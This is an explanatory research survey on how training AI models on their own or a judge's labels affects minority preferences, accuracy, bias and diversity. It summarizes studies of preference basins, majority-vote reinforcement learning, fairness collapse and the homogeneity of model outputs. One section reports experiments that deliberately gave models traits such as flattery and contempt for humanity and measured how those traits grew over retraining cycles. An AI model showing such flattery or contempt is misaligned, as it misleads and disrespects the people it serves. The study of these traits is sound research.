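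Most people's preferences are less absolute. Falahati and colleagues define a group's basin as the answers whose reward is close to the highest that group gives. On the job question, recommendations might form one basin and lists of questions the other. Leakage occurs when one group's selections also help the other group's basin. If a group's reward drops by Δ from its own basin to the other, its leakage factor κ is about e^(−Δ). A factor of 0.1 means the group gives the other group's answers a tenth of the weight of its own, so it would choose its own answer in 91% of direct comparisons.

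For large K, both basins are certain to keep some share if

κ₁ < q < 1 − κ₂

Each group's share of the selections must exceed its leakage factor. The proof also assumes that the model starts with some answers in each basin and that no answers outside the basins increase their share. As leakage falls to zero, the basins' shares approach q and 1 − q.

With only two answers and equally firm groups, the result has a simple form. If the minority makes a share m of the selections, and people on each side choose their own answer in a fraction s of direct comparisons, the minority answer settles at

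(m + s − 1) / (2s − 1)

or at zero if this is negative. The table gives some examples:

| How often people choose their own side's answer | 40% minority | 30% minority | 10% minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 40% | 30% | 9% |
| 95% | 39% | 28% | 6% |
| 90% | 38% | 25% | 0% |
| 80% | 33% | 17% | 0% |
| 70% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Members of a smaller minority must choose their own answer more consistently for the minority to survive. A 40% minority keeps most of its share even if its members choose the majority's answer one time in five, but a 10% minority disappears if its members do so one time in ten.

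A compromise answer can also replace the answers both groups prefer. Suppose answer D recommends taking the job and adds a short list of questions. If the two groups never choose each other's answers, but each prefers its own answer to D only 60% of the time, D becomes more common and eventually replaces both A and B. Falahati and colleagues would treat D as a basin of its own. In their simulations with points on a plane, the model similarly settled on a region between the two groups' favorite points when those points were less than about two units apart. People may be happy with D, but a model trained on it no longer gives either group its first choice.

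### The link to bargaining

Falahati and colleagues connect the 60/40 outcome to Nash bargaining, a standard economic model of how two parties divide the benefits of an agreement. The solution maximizes the product of their gains over what each would get without a deal. Here, a group's fallback is a model that gives only the other group's answers. If the first group's answers have a share a, the two gains are proportional to a and 1 − a, and the weighted product is

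a^q × (1 − a)^(1 − q)

This is largest when a = q. It is zero when either group gets nothing, so by this standard, erasing the minority is the worst possible result.

However, the solution is only as fair as the value of q, which the team describes as either the relative size of the two groups or a policy choice about how much influence each should have. A developer who gives one group 95% of the selections still reaches a Nash bargaining solution.

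### Why the number of candidates matters

These results depend on having many candidates. Suppose again that six people always choose A and four always choose B, but each person sees only two answers. Starting from 60/40, both answers are A in 36% of pairs, so the people who want B can't choose it there. Both are B in 16% of pairs, and the remaining 48% contain one of each. The next model's share of B is

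0.16 + 0.4 × 0.48 = 0.35

After ten rounds B's share is 7%, and it keeps falling toward zero. With three candidates it would settle at 20%, and with four at 32%. A rare answer with share b appears in about K × b of the sets of K candidates, and a firm minority makes the selection in a fraction m of those. The minority's answer can therefore recover from being rare only if K is greater than 1/m. For a 10% minority, that means more than ten candidates per set.

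Falahati and colleagues prove that the gap between finite and unlimited K shrinks as K grows. In their simulations, sets of 256 or more behaved almost like the unlimited case. Preference datasets such as MultiPref compare only two responses at a time, so retraining on the winners alone would not give minorities the protection the theorem describes.

### Images selected by several groups

The team tested the method for 25 rounds on CIFAR-10, using the same kind of generator as Ferbach and colleagues. Each simulated group wanted one class of image, such as airplanes. The table shows the entropy of the classes in the final output, measured in nats (using natural logarithms), so ten equally common classes would score 2.303. The last column converts each entropy into the number of equally common classes that would produce it.

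| Share of selections for each group | Class entropy (nats) | Equivalent number of classes |
|---|---|---|
| One group, 100% | 0.032 | 1.0 |
| Two groups, 10/90 | 0.010 | 1.0 |
| Two groups, 20/80 | 0.113 | 1.1 |
| Two groups, 30/70 | 0.036 | 1.0 |
| Two groups, 40/60 | 0.791 | 2.2 |
| Two groups, 50/50 | 1.098 | 3.0 |
| Three equal groups | 1.357 | 3.9 |
| Four equal groups | 1.670 | 5.3 |
| Five equal groups | 1.687 | 5.4 |

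Balanced groups prevented collapse, and image quality improved as their number grew. But a minority with 30% of the selections did no better than one with none. The entropy was 0.036, which means that more than 99% of the images belonged to a single class. A 30/70 split between two classes that matched the selections would have an entropy of 0.611.

The theory doesn't predict such a sharp drop when leakage is small. In the team's simulations of the idealized update, a group with 10% of the selections kept 9% to 10% of the output. A real generator trained on a few thousand selected images may lose small groups for reasons the equations leave out, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

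A group's size relative to the other groups may matter more than its share of all selections. The output remained varied when five equal groups each made 20% of the selections, but when there were only two groups, a minority making 20% had almost no effect on variety.

The 40/60 result is encouraging for the job question, but many minorities are smaller than 40%. A developer could protect a 30% minority by giving it half of the selections, but this would overrepresent it in the output. The developer would also need to know which groups exist and have a separate reward for each. A single AI judge with one set of scores doesn't identify the groups or provide separate rewards for them.

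Another experiment replaced the class rewards with three reward models that score how appealing an image is. Using all three gave better and more varied images than using any one or two of them. But without the model that rates aesthetics, the variety in aesthetic scores fell to roughly the level seen with a single reward. Adding more preferences therefore protects the ones used in selection, but not necessarily others.

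### Two tests with text

In a test with text, Falahati and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model for 20 rounds with two groups that wanted answers of different lengths. Each group made half of the selections, and its reward fell by one point for every word above or below its target. The further apart the targets were, the more varied the lengths remained, as measured by entropy. This fits the theory, but entropy can't show whether the model kept writing answers near both targets or spread them across the range between. The researchers also tested only equal groups, so the experiment doesn't show whether a 30% minority would fare better in text than it did with images.

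The other test is closer to how developers train chatbots. Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small open language model, wrote 500 responses per round for 30 rounds, and the team retrained it on the selected ones. One reward model scored helpfulness and another scored safety. Selecting on either score alone made the responses worse on the other. Alternating at random between the two kept both scores competitive.

It also kept the wording more varied. About 60% of the two-word sequences in the output were distinct, compared with 47% to 49% under a single reward. Perplexity on held-out text ended at about 6 instead of 8 to 9, which suggests that the model's language ability deteriorated less. However, most people want both helpfulness and safety to some degree, so balancing them is easier than preserving the views of people who want opposite answers to the same question.

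### Owners, other models and changing tastes

When the group that selects is chosen at random, an answer can survive if either group strongly favors it. Selection in sequence is stricter because an answer has to pass both groups' filters. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) considers a loop in which a model's owner selects training data, and then the public decides which of the new model's outputs to share and keep.

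If the owner's favorites are A and D and the public's are B and D, only D survives. If they have no favorites in common, the owner's preferences set the range of answers, and the public's choices matter only within it. The order of the loop gives the owner this advantage, because the model trains directly on the owner's selections. In a GPT-2 test where the public wanted answers of five or six words and the owner wanted shorter ones, the average length settled at about four words.

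The paper also proves that when the two sides' favorites differ, no such loop can simultaneously keep the answers only one side favors, give both sides equal influence, and reach the same result from every starting model. The theorem applies to fixed preferences and this selection rule.

Training on another model's output can also undermine a group's choices. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) tested two image models, one with a reward for warm colors and the other with a reward for cool ones. Half of each model's training data was real, and the rest was synthetic images selected by reward. Adding more selected images to the warm model's training data raised its score for warm colors when no more than 30% of its synthetic data came from the cool model, but lowered the score in a setting with a larger share. So even when a community carefully selects answers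 for its own model, learning from models with different preferences could still move that model away from what the community wants.

People's preferences may also move toward what a model shows them. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proves that without human data, an option with a large enough early advantage can come to dominate both the model's output and users' tastes. In the paper's CIFAR-10 test, the share of airplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds when simulated users initially favored airplanes, and the output shifted toward cats when they initially favored cats.

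These users' tastes moved only 1% of the way toward the model's output in each round, so selection alone would probably have caused much of the collapse. But if tastes shift over a longer period, new human labels may no longer restore the original minority answer, because fewer people would still choose it.

When 90% of the training data was real, the ten classes stayed close to equal from either starting point. Wei and colleagues also looked for a cheaper way to keep four protected classes at 8% of the output or more. With 50% real data, an even mix of real photographs left those classes at 6% to 8%. A mix that favored the protected classes kept them at 8% to 11% with only 33% real data. An even mix also met the target with 80% real data, but it cost about one and a half times as much. To use the cheaper method, a developer must choose which minority options to protect before they disappear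 from the output.

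## What experiments over several rounds have measured

When language models repeatedly train on text from earlier models, each generation departs further from the original data and loses more of its rare content. Shumailov and colleagues named this model collapse in 2023. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in 2024 that developers can prevent it by adding each generation's text to the human data instead of replacing the human data.

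That work concerned generated text in general. Later experiments are closer to relabeling because a model's own answers determine what the next version learns. Most of them don't measure disagreement, so their results apply only indirectly to the job question.

### Training on a model's own majority vote

In test-time reinforcement learning, a model answers an unlabeled question many times. The most common answer becomes the label, and training rewards every attempt that matches it. The updated model's most common answer then becomes the label for the next update, so each update is a small relabeling round with hard labels.

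In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran this loop with five small models on six benchmarks. The starkest result came from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a high-school math competition. The model's most common answer was wrong on almost every problem from the start. Over as many as 240 passes through the problems, the share of attempts that gave the most common answer climbed toward 100%, while accuracy fell to zero.

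Accuracy had little room to fall, since the model solved only 0.8% of the problems before training. The growing unanimity is more informative, because nothing outside the model supported those answers. The same model's accuracy fell much further on math questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, from 39.5% to 10.9% after plain majority-vote training. But across all 30 combinations of model and benchmark, this training raised accuracy in 23, lowered it in four, and ended in collapse in three.

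Voting helps when the answer a model gives most often is correct. A small sample can miss that answer, and more attempts fix this quickly. For questions with two possible answers, Wang and colleagues give the bound

chance that the vote misses the model's most common answer ≤ e^(−2mγ²)

where m is the number of attempts and γ is how far that answer's share exceeds one half. If the most common answer is wrong, however, more attempts only make the wrong label more certain. On the job question, where γ is 0.1, a vote among 33 attempts would record B about 12% of the time and a vote among 65 about 5%.

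*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tracks individual problems through this kind of training. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, overall accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. Yet the paper classes 53.8% of the problems as degraded, meaning that the model could initially solve them but became less accurate on them, and only 0.2% as newly learned. The model must still have solved some of the degraded problems part of the time, because overall accuracy could not otherwise have exceeded 46.2%. The gains came mainly from problems that the model already tended to solve and now solved more reliably.

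On the problems that ended up degraded or always wrong, the correct answer won about 58% of the early votes. By the final third of training it almost never won, and these problems rarely recovered. The degraded share was smaller for stronger models. It was 13.8% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.8% for Qwen3-4B, which already solved about three quarters of the problems reliably before training.

Lin and colleagues found a warning sign that can be measured without knowing the correct answers. This is the flip rate, the share of problems whose majority answer changes from one update to the next. It was high while no single answer dominated and fell once one did, before overall accuracy visibly dropped. For Llama on MATH-500, 41.1% of attempts were correct while the flip rate was high, compared with 3.3% after it had collapsed.

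As part of its remedy, the team gives a small reward to any losing answer that gets at least a quarter of the votes. This alone raised Llama's final accuracy on MATH-500 from 52.1% to 55.8%, and two further safeguards brought it to 57.3%. On a contested question, the rule would reward a 40% minority but usually not a 20% one. The reward also applies only while the majority answer keeps changing. With 64 attempts and a steady 60/40 split, the majority would change between consecutive votes only about 10% of the time, so a lasting disagreement could look settled and the minority answer could lose the reward.

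In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) use outside evidence instead. A language model turns each solution into a short program, runs it, and checks whether the result matches the solution's answer. Confirmed answers get extra votes. If six attempts agree on a wrong answer and four on the right one, doubling the votes of the four makes the right answer win 8–6 instead of losing 6–4. On AIME 2024, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 15.8% under plain majority voting to 20.8%. No program can confirm whether someone should take a job in another city, so the corresponding outside evidence for that question is a set of answers from people.

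These experiments apply only partly to contested questions. The reward depends only on which answer is most common, so that answer's share can grow in the same way when both answers are reasonable. But the loss of the minority answer would be harder to notice. A math benchmark eventually exposes a false consensus, whereas on the job question the developer would see a more consistent model that agrees more often with the majority. The loss may also happen at a different speed, because these models solved problems instead of judging other answers, and none started from a measured human split.

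### Six rounds of preference training

Variety can shrink even when every label is right. In *DIVE*, Qin, Liu and Liu (2025) trained Mistral-7B for up to six rounds on two sets of math problems, GSM8K (grade-school level) and the harder MATH. In each round, the latest model wrote 10 or 50 solutions per question. The team used the known final answers to pair correct solutions with incorrect ones, then trained the model on the pairs with DPO.

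Accuracy rose by 10 to 12 points on GSM8K and 2 to 4 points on MATH, usually peaking between the fourth and sixth rounds, but the solutions became more alike in wording and meaning. Diversity fell more when the model wrote 50 solutions per question than when it wrote 10. The share of questions with at least one correct solution in 50 attempts hardly changed, which suggests that training mostly increased how often the model produced solutions it could already find.

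The variety of correct solutions fell most on easy questions. It dropped by 43.8% on questions the model solved at least 80% of the time, compared with 19.7% on those it solved less than 20% of the time.

Qin and colleagues reduced the loss of variety by keeping solutions from all earlier rounds and choosing a varied set for training. On GSM8K, with 50 new solutions per round, the score for distinct word sequences was 0.448, compared with 0.309 under ordinary training, and accuracy was slightly higher (72.2% versus 71.8%). On MATH, the same change raised the score from 0.612 to 0.692 but lowered the share of questions solved within 50 attempts from 60.6% to 58.6%.

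Keeping old solutions also preserved more variety than generating more new ones. In one comparison, a pool built from 60 solutions per question over six rounds kept more variety than one of 210 fresh solutions. The older solutions presumably included approaches that later models had mostly stopped producing. Developers have a similar reason to keep their original human votes, even after a judge has relabeled the items.

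However, the correct solutions in this experiment reach the same answer by different routes, so their variety is weak evidence of how people would divide between two answers. Choosing solutions purely for variety lowered accuracy, so the team first removed those that differed greatly from the rest. On a contested question, this step of the remedy might remove the minority's answer.

### Gender bias over five rounds

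In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026), the pattern at risk is people working in jobs associated with the other gender. The researchers first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on 27,752 human-written biographies, divided evenly among 28 professions. In each of five further rounds, they trained the model on biographies written by its latest version.

In the "seeded" runs, each new biography began with the first 30 tokens of a human-written one, so the model wrote only about half of the text. In the "few-shot" runs, the prompt contained three human-written examples, and the model wrote the whole biography. Some runs continued training the latest model in every round, while others restarted from the same earlier model, so only the text carried over between rounds.

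The team tested for bias by giving each model human-written biographies it had not trained on and asking it to choose between the right profession and a related one, for example between nurse and physician. The gender gap summarizes how much the rate of correct answers differs between men and women in the same profession. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%.

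| Round | MMLU, seeded | Gap, seeded | MMLU, few-shot | Gap, few-shot | Gap, seeded with restarts | Gap, few-shot with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.1 | 13.2 | 42.1 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| 1 | 42.0 | 15.8 | 40.6 | 16.4 | 17.5 | 16.4 |
| 2 | 39.5 | 15.4 | 38.8 | 18.8 | 17.4 | 16.4 |
| 3 | 35.5 | 15.9 | 29.2 | 15.6 | 14.2 | 18.2 |
| 4 | 33.8 | 20.4 | 26.9 | 13.9 | 18.3 | 19.7 |
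| 5 | 32.1 | 19.4 | 24.6 | 13.5 | 17.9 | 18.9 |

In the seeded runs without restarts, the gap rose from 13.18 to 19.38, while perplexity, which is lower when text is easier to predict, fell from 16.07 to 10.55. The team calculated perplexity on each round's own training text, so the drop shows that the synthetic biographies became more predictable. It is not evidence that the model got better at predicting human writing.

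Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before general ability declines. The first round of the seeded runs supports this, since the gap between men and women widened by 2.7 points while MMLU scores barely changed. But the gap grew most in round four, after MMLU scores had dropped by 6.6 points. In the few-shot runs without restarts, the gap peaked in round two and then returned almost to where it started. By then the model did no better than guessing on MMLU, and its accuracy at identifying professions had fallen from 80% to 72%. Part of the narrowing may reflect a weaker model, because a model that guessed every profession at random would treat men and women equally.

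With restarts, the seeded gap widened in the first round and then moved up and down without a clear trend. Swings of three or four points between neighboring rounds suggest that chance considerably affects these figures. Two other bias tests also gave conflicting results for the seeded runs without restarts. On SoFA, which measures how much a model's probabilities vary with gender, the bias score doubled. On CrowS-Pairs, the share of cases in which the model favored the stereotyped sentence fell slightly overall, from 57.8% to 55.6%.

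Whether a man works as a nurse is a matter of fact, so this gap measures errors rather than lost opinions. The result still matters for minority judgments because it shows that a common association can strengthen while the number developers watch during training improves. It also shows that including human text in every round doesn't always prevent this. About half of each seeded biography was human-written, but that half was always the opening, which may not have contained the details the model was losing.

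Even one round of AI labeling can make a classifier worse at recognizing rare categories. Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct label existing texts and trained a small classifier on those labels. On tweets with hate speech or offensive language, its accuracy was 83.9%, compared with 91.1% for a classifier trained on the dataset's original labels. Macro-F1, which weights rare and common categories equally, dropped much further, from 75.2 to 56.5.

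A rare category is different from a minority judgment, since everyone may agree that a particular tweet is hateful, but accuracy understates the loss of either. Lu and Smith recovered most of the difference by showing the language model different examples and substituting human labels for the model's labels that changed, which brought macro-F1 to 74.1.

### When traits persist without growing

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) provide the main evidence against a general tendency for loops to amplify a model's existing leanings, in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. The team used models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families and gave each model one of seven traits, such as superstitious optimism, flattery or contempt for humanity. Each model answered open-ended questions about personal dilemmas, and the team trained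 a fresh copy of the original model on the answers. That copy then wrote the next set of answers.

GPT-4o mini rated from 1 to 100 how strongly each model showed its trait. Roe and colleagues counted a trait as amplified if its score in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points above that of the first model trained to have it.

Amplification was rare when models imitated earlier answers, and small changes to a run could prevent it. Superstitious optimism grew in some runs that began with 24 examples of the trait, but almost disappeared by the sixth cycle in runs that began with 26. When the team took one run in which the trait had grown and repeated it ten times from the same first model with new random seeds, the trait never grew again. Flattery grew in five of ten such repeats. With enough data, traits usually held steady, in one case for 20 cycles. When the experiment used free-form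 documents instead of chat answers, amplification occurred in only 12 of 270 trials.

The traits that did grow under imitation generally made the text less coherent. One model scored near the maximum for superstitious optimism by writing almost nothing except emoji associated with luck.

Preference training with DPO was the exception. The team always marked the latest model's answer as preferred and the original model's as rejected, and continued training the latest model in each cycle. Traits grew under a wide range of settings, and the text often remained readable, although its sentences became much shorter. When the team restarted from the original model in every cycle, amplification mostly disappeared. It occurred in only one configuration, with a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and stopped after the second cycle.

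This pattern fits the calculations for the job question, both for copying labels and for repeated training for reward. But restarts are not a complete safeguard, since the gender gap in Proskurina and colleagues' experiment widened even with them.

The team decided in advance that the latest model's answer would always win, so no judge chose between the answers. The DPO result therefore shows the effect of a consistent preference over several cycles, but not whether a real AI judge would have one.

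The other difficulty is that a trait score is an average, so it can stay steady under random drift while the answers to individual questions become unanimous. A model could therefore pass Roe and colleagues' test for stability after losing most of the disagreement it started with.

The team measured variety in the DPO runs using the branching factor, which reflects how widely a model spreads its probability over possible continuations. The branching factor initially rose as traits grew stronger, then fell in the runs where coherence broke down. A model can therefore lean more strongly toward one outlook while expressing it in more varied ways, and a developer who checked only the variety of the wording would miss the change in outlook.

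### Do current models already give the same answers?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied many models at one point in time, not over several rounds. They collected 26,000 open-ended user requests in a dataset called Infinity-Chat and compared different models' answers. For the prompt "Write a metaphor involving time", they reported that 1,250 answers from 25 models formed two main clusters, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver. On average, the 50 most similar answers to a prompt came from about eight different models.

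Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) checked this in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, using answers from 15 newer models and answers from 43 models that the original team had shared. They had a language model identify what each metaphor compared time to. A river appeared in 90.2% of the shared answers and 80.5% of the new ones. Weaving, the reported second cluster, appeared in only 3.3% and 13.6%, respectively. The answers had one dominant image and many uncommon ones.

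Both sides therefore agree that models' metaphors for time are concentrated. Among the 617 new answers that used a single metaphor, 85.1% used a river, and the entropy equaled that of 1.86 equally common images. However, time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested, so this result exaggerates how alike models are in general.

Schaeffer and colleagues also object to the baseline. Jiang and colleagues measured the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by converting each into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. Even under a sampling method meant to increase variety, 61.2% of pairs scored above 0.8. The baseline was the similarity of answers to unrelated prompts, typically about 0.11, and almost any two relevant answers to the same prompt would score higher than that.

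Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt. The typical similarity score was already 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of pairs scored above 0.8. The original share above 0.8 is two to three times as high, so some excess similarity remains, but much less than the first baseline implied.

Neither team has a reliable human comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts but suspected that AI had written most of them, so they did not use them as a baseline. A group of human writers might also usually compare time to a river, as people have since antiquity.

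Rewording the prompt can reduce the concentration. With the strongest rewordings, such as asking the model to be a poet who avoids clichés, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose only slightly, from 3.3 to 4.0, and that increase could have been due to chance.

These comparisons can't show whether training on AI output made the models alike, because neither study follows successive generations. Shared human sources could also have made them alike. But the concentration still limits a judge's choices. If a developer drew four of the single-metaphor answers at random, all four would use a river about 52% of the time.

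### The missing experiment

None of these experiments compares a preference judge's label entropy with a human label distribution from one generation to the next. The loops differ in what supplied the training signal and what the researchers tracked:

| Experiment | Models | Length | Training signal | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Five models from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters | Up to 240 passes | Mostly the model's majority answer | Accuracy |
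| Lin and colleagues | Three models from 3 to 7 billion parameters | Repeated updates | The model's majority answer | Accuracy on each problem |
| Qin and colleagues | Mistral-7B | Up to 6 rounds | Answer key | Accuracy and variety of solutions |
| Proskurina and colleagues | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 5 rounds | The model's own text | Gender gap |
| Roe and colleagues | Qwen3 and Llama 3 | Up to 20 cycles | The model's own text, or a fixed preference for it | Strength of a trait |

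Jiang and colleagues have already collected the human judgments for the comparison, with 25 votes on each of 500 pairs of answers and 25 ratings for each of 750 single answers. Reward models and AI judges matched the average human scores less closely on items people disagreed on. They also did worse among answers of similar quality, although some decline is expected because the differences are smaller. The team tested each model once and did not retrain any on its own labels.

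A developer could reserve those 500 pairs as a test set that no judge labels or trains on. In each round, the current judge would label several thousand other pairs, and a new judge would train on those labels. The developer would measure the new judge against the reserved votes before letting it label anything. Five to ten rounds would be better than one or two, because sharpening starts slowly.

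Separate runs should use hard, sampled and soft labels and keep everything else the same. Given Roe and colleagues' results, experiments should also compare judges that start afresh in every round with judges carried over from the previous round, and should repeat each run with several random seeds. Another run could train on the original human votes for the same number of rounds, to separate the effect of AI labels from that of repeated training.

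After each round, the developer would record the judge's probability for every reserved pair and calculate majority-label accuracy, total variation distance and entropy, with entropy calculated separately for agreed and divided pairs. With 25 votes on a 60/40 pair, even a perfect judge's total variation distance would average about 0.08 by chance, so the developer would need to average over many pairs. The average minority share would help identify the cause of any loss, since sharpening lowers that share and random drift does not.

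One run could also test how much human data is enough to stop the loss. Adding one fresh human vote to each of 1,000 training pairs in each of five rounds would take 5,000 votes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists the cost of a human comparison as $2 to $5, so the votes would cost $10,000 to $25,000.

Finally, the people who voted on the reserved pairs could explain their choices and review them a month later, as the annotators did for *VariErr NLI*. The developer could then check whether the loop is faster to remove the votes people withdraw than the minority votes they keep.

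## Whether convergence removes noise or removes values

When a judge's labels become more unanimous with every round, the data may be losing labeling mistakes or opinions that people would defend. Accuracy measured against the majority label rises in both cases. The case for welcoming this convergence is strong, because under some conditions a model provably improves by training on its own hard labels.

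### When a model can correct its own labels

*Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy* (Das, Dhillon and colleagues, 2025) studies tasks with two labels. It assumes that every item has one true label and that a straight boundary separates the two classes, with a gap between them. Each recorded label is wrong with probability p, which is below one half and doesn't depend on the item or on any other label.

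The first model's prediction for an item is in effect a vote among the recorded labels, with the labels of similar items counting more. The developer then replaces every recorded label with the model's prediction and trains a second model on these predictions.

When an item far from the boundary between classes has a wrong label, the model can still predict the right one because most similar items are labeled correctly. Near the boundary, similar items are more evenly split between labels, and the model errs more often. If the classes are far enough apart, the predicted labels are more accurate overall than the recorded ones, so a second model trained on the predictions learns from cleaner data. In a simulation with 300 items and 40% wrong labels, this retraining raised accuracy from 89% to 97.7% when the classes were well separated. When they were closer together, accuracy stayed at 68%.

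For a model with d features, Das and colleagues prove that retraining helps if p is close enough to one half and the number of items n falls in this range, ignoring constant factors:

d/(1 − 2p)² × log[d/(1 − 2p)²] ≲ n ≲ d²/(1 − 2p)²

The lower limit exists because the first model has to become more accurate than the labels it learned from. At p = 0.4, 1/(1 − 2p)² is 25, so learning takes roughly 25 times as many items as with clean labels.

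The team also tested a stricter version, which keeps only the items where the model's prediction matches the recorded label. In three of these tests, they scrambled the labels on purpose, as developers sometimes do to protect privacy. In the last test, the wrong labels were real human mistakes.

| Dataset | Correct labels in training data | First model's accuracy | Retrained on all predictions | Retrained on matches only |
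|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 32.6% | 57.8% | 60.1% | 63.8% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 22.4% | 23.5% | 24.4% | 30.0% |
| News articles | 35.5% | 69.2% | 75.6% | 81.0% |
| CIFAR-100, human mistakes | – | 55.5% | 56.9% | 57.7% |

On CIFAR-10, only about 31% of the images passed the filter, but 76% of their labels were correct. The filter helped less with human mistakes, adding 2.2 points, compared with 3.7 for scrambled labels at a similar starting accuracy. People probably make the same mistake on similar images, in which case the neighbors that should outvote a wrong label share it. The theorem doesn't cover such errors.

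Throwing away the recorded labels also wastes information. Javanmard, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Boost via Optimal Retraining*, derive the best way to combine them with the model's predictions. For two classes that form bell-shaped clusters, the ideal training target depends on the probability of the true label given both pieces of evidence:

log-odds of A = log-odds from the model ± ln[(1 − p)/p]

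The sign is plus if the recorded label is A and minus if it is B. Suppose the model gives A a probability of 80% and the recorded label is B. If raters are wrong 40% of the time, the combined probability of A is 73%. If they are wrong only 10% of the time, it is 31%, so B is more likely.

Javanmard and colleagues ran ten rounds of a practical version of their retraining method on images with 45% wrong labels. Accuracy rose from 64.6% to 71.4% at identifying pneumonia and from 58.1% to 76.6% at telling pho from ramen. Training on the model's hard predictions alone reached 68.1% on pneumonia and 62.6% on pho and ramen. But they also show that retraining can hurt a model that is already good, even when the method combines the evidence in the best way.

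*The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model* (Takanami, Takahashi and Sakata, 2025) analyzes classes that overlap, so no boundary separates them perfectly. Most of the benefit again came from removing noise, which hard labels usually did about as well as soft ones. But accuracy fell after too many stages of self-distillation, and learning from the model's own labels was harder when one class was rarer than the other.

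### One true answer or one population

The retraining theorems share their central assumption with a much older method. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979), Dawid and Skene estimated how often each observer makes mistakes in patient records when nobody knows the right answers. Their method gives each observer a table of how likely they are to record each label for each true answer. It first estimates the true answers from the recorded labels, then re-estimates the error rates from those answers, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing.

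The method doesn't always pick the majority's label. Suppose A and B are equally common, four raters who are right 70% of the time choose A, and one who is right 99% of the time chooses B. The odds for A are (0.7/0.3)⁴ × (0.01/0.99), or about 0.3, so the probability of A is only 23%. For a medical record, this is much better than counting votes.

Suppose 100 people vote on the job question and split 60/40. If the method estimates that each of them is right 60% of the time, the odds for A are (0.6/0.4)^(60 − 40), or about 3,300 to 1, which makes the probability that A is the true answer 99.97%. More votes at the same ratio would bring that probability even closer to 100%. A pollster would use the extra votes to estimate more precisely the share of people who prefer B, which would stay at 40%. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but if the job question has no true answer, only the pollster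 is estimating something that exists.

Retraining pools votes across similar items instead of across raters, but it has the same problem. If 40% of the labels on pairs like the job question favor B, the records look the same whether those labels are mistakes or sincere preferences, so we can't tell from them whether the theorem applies.

If the preferences are sincere, retraining on hard labels moves the model away from the 60/40 split that the developer wants to know about. Das and colleagues find that the benefit of retraining grows as p approaches one half. If the supposed errors are dissent, p is near one half on the most evenly divided questions, where treating the majority answer as the truth does the most damage.

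In preference data, sincere disagreement appears to be more common than error. Zhang and colleagues attributed most of the disagreement they examined to individual preferences, and annotators stood by most of the extra labels in VariErr NLI when they reviewed their own work. But this still leaves many real errors, which a developer would also keep by protecting every minority label.

### Acting on one answer

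A third position is that the disagreement is real but convergence is still justified, because a system often has to choose one action, such as answering a request or refusing it. If 10% of people would find instructions for poisoning a neighbor's dog acceptable, it doesn't follow that a chatbot should provide them one time in ten. People can sincerely hold judgments that are misinformed or that disregard someone else's rights.

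This is a good argument against copying the population's split into a system's behavior, but a weaker one for deleting the split from the data, since a developer can choose one action and still keep the votes. The votes may also change the choice. Suppose 35% of people find a comment threatening, and the developer considers leaving up a threatening comment three times as bad as removing a harmless one. If each person's judgment is treated as equally likely to be right, the expected harm is 0.35 × 3 = 1.05 for leaving the comment up and 0.65 for removing it. The developer should remove it, although the majority label is "not threatening". If only 20% found it threatening, the figures would be 0.60 and 0.80, and the comment should stay.

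Keeping individual votes also shows whether the same people lose every time. Suppose 100 people split 60/40 on each of 100 questions and the majority always decides. If the divisions are unrelated, each person gets their way on about 60 questions, but if the same 40 people dissent throughout, those 40 never get their way. Both cases produce the same hard labels and the same vote shares for each question, so the developer needs to know which votes came from the same person to tell them apart.

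In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways for a system to accommodate disagreement. It can present the range of reasonable answers, adopt a perspective that the user requests, or give answers in the same proportions as a chosen population. On the job question, the first system might explain the case for accepting and the case for waiting. The second would give a cautious user the list of questions, and the third would choose A 60% of the time. Only the third needs the 60/40 figure, but all three need a record that some people prefer B and why they do.

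Even when a dataset records how the votes split, someone still has to decide whose votes should count and which answers are reasonable, and can decide badly. Later developers can revisit a bad decision if they have the votes, but if they have only a hard label, they have to collect the votes again.

AI judges tend to discard this information even when the model has it. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, questions with two defensible answers, such as whether a large social circle is better than a few close friends. When asked these questions directly, the models often chose a neutral option. When they judged two short arguments for opposite answers, they were much more likely to pick a side, even though they could call a tie.

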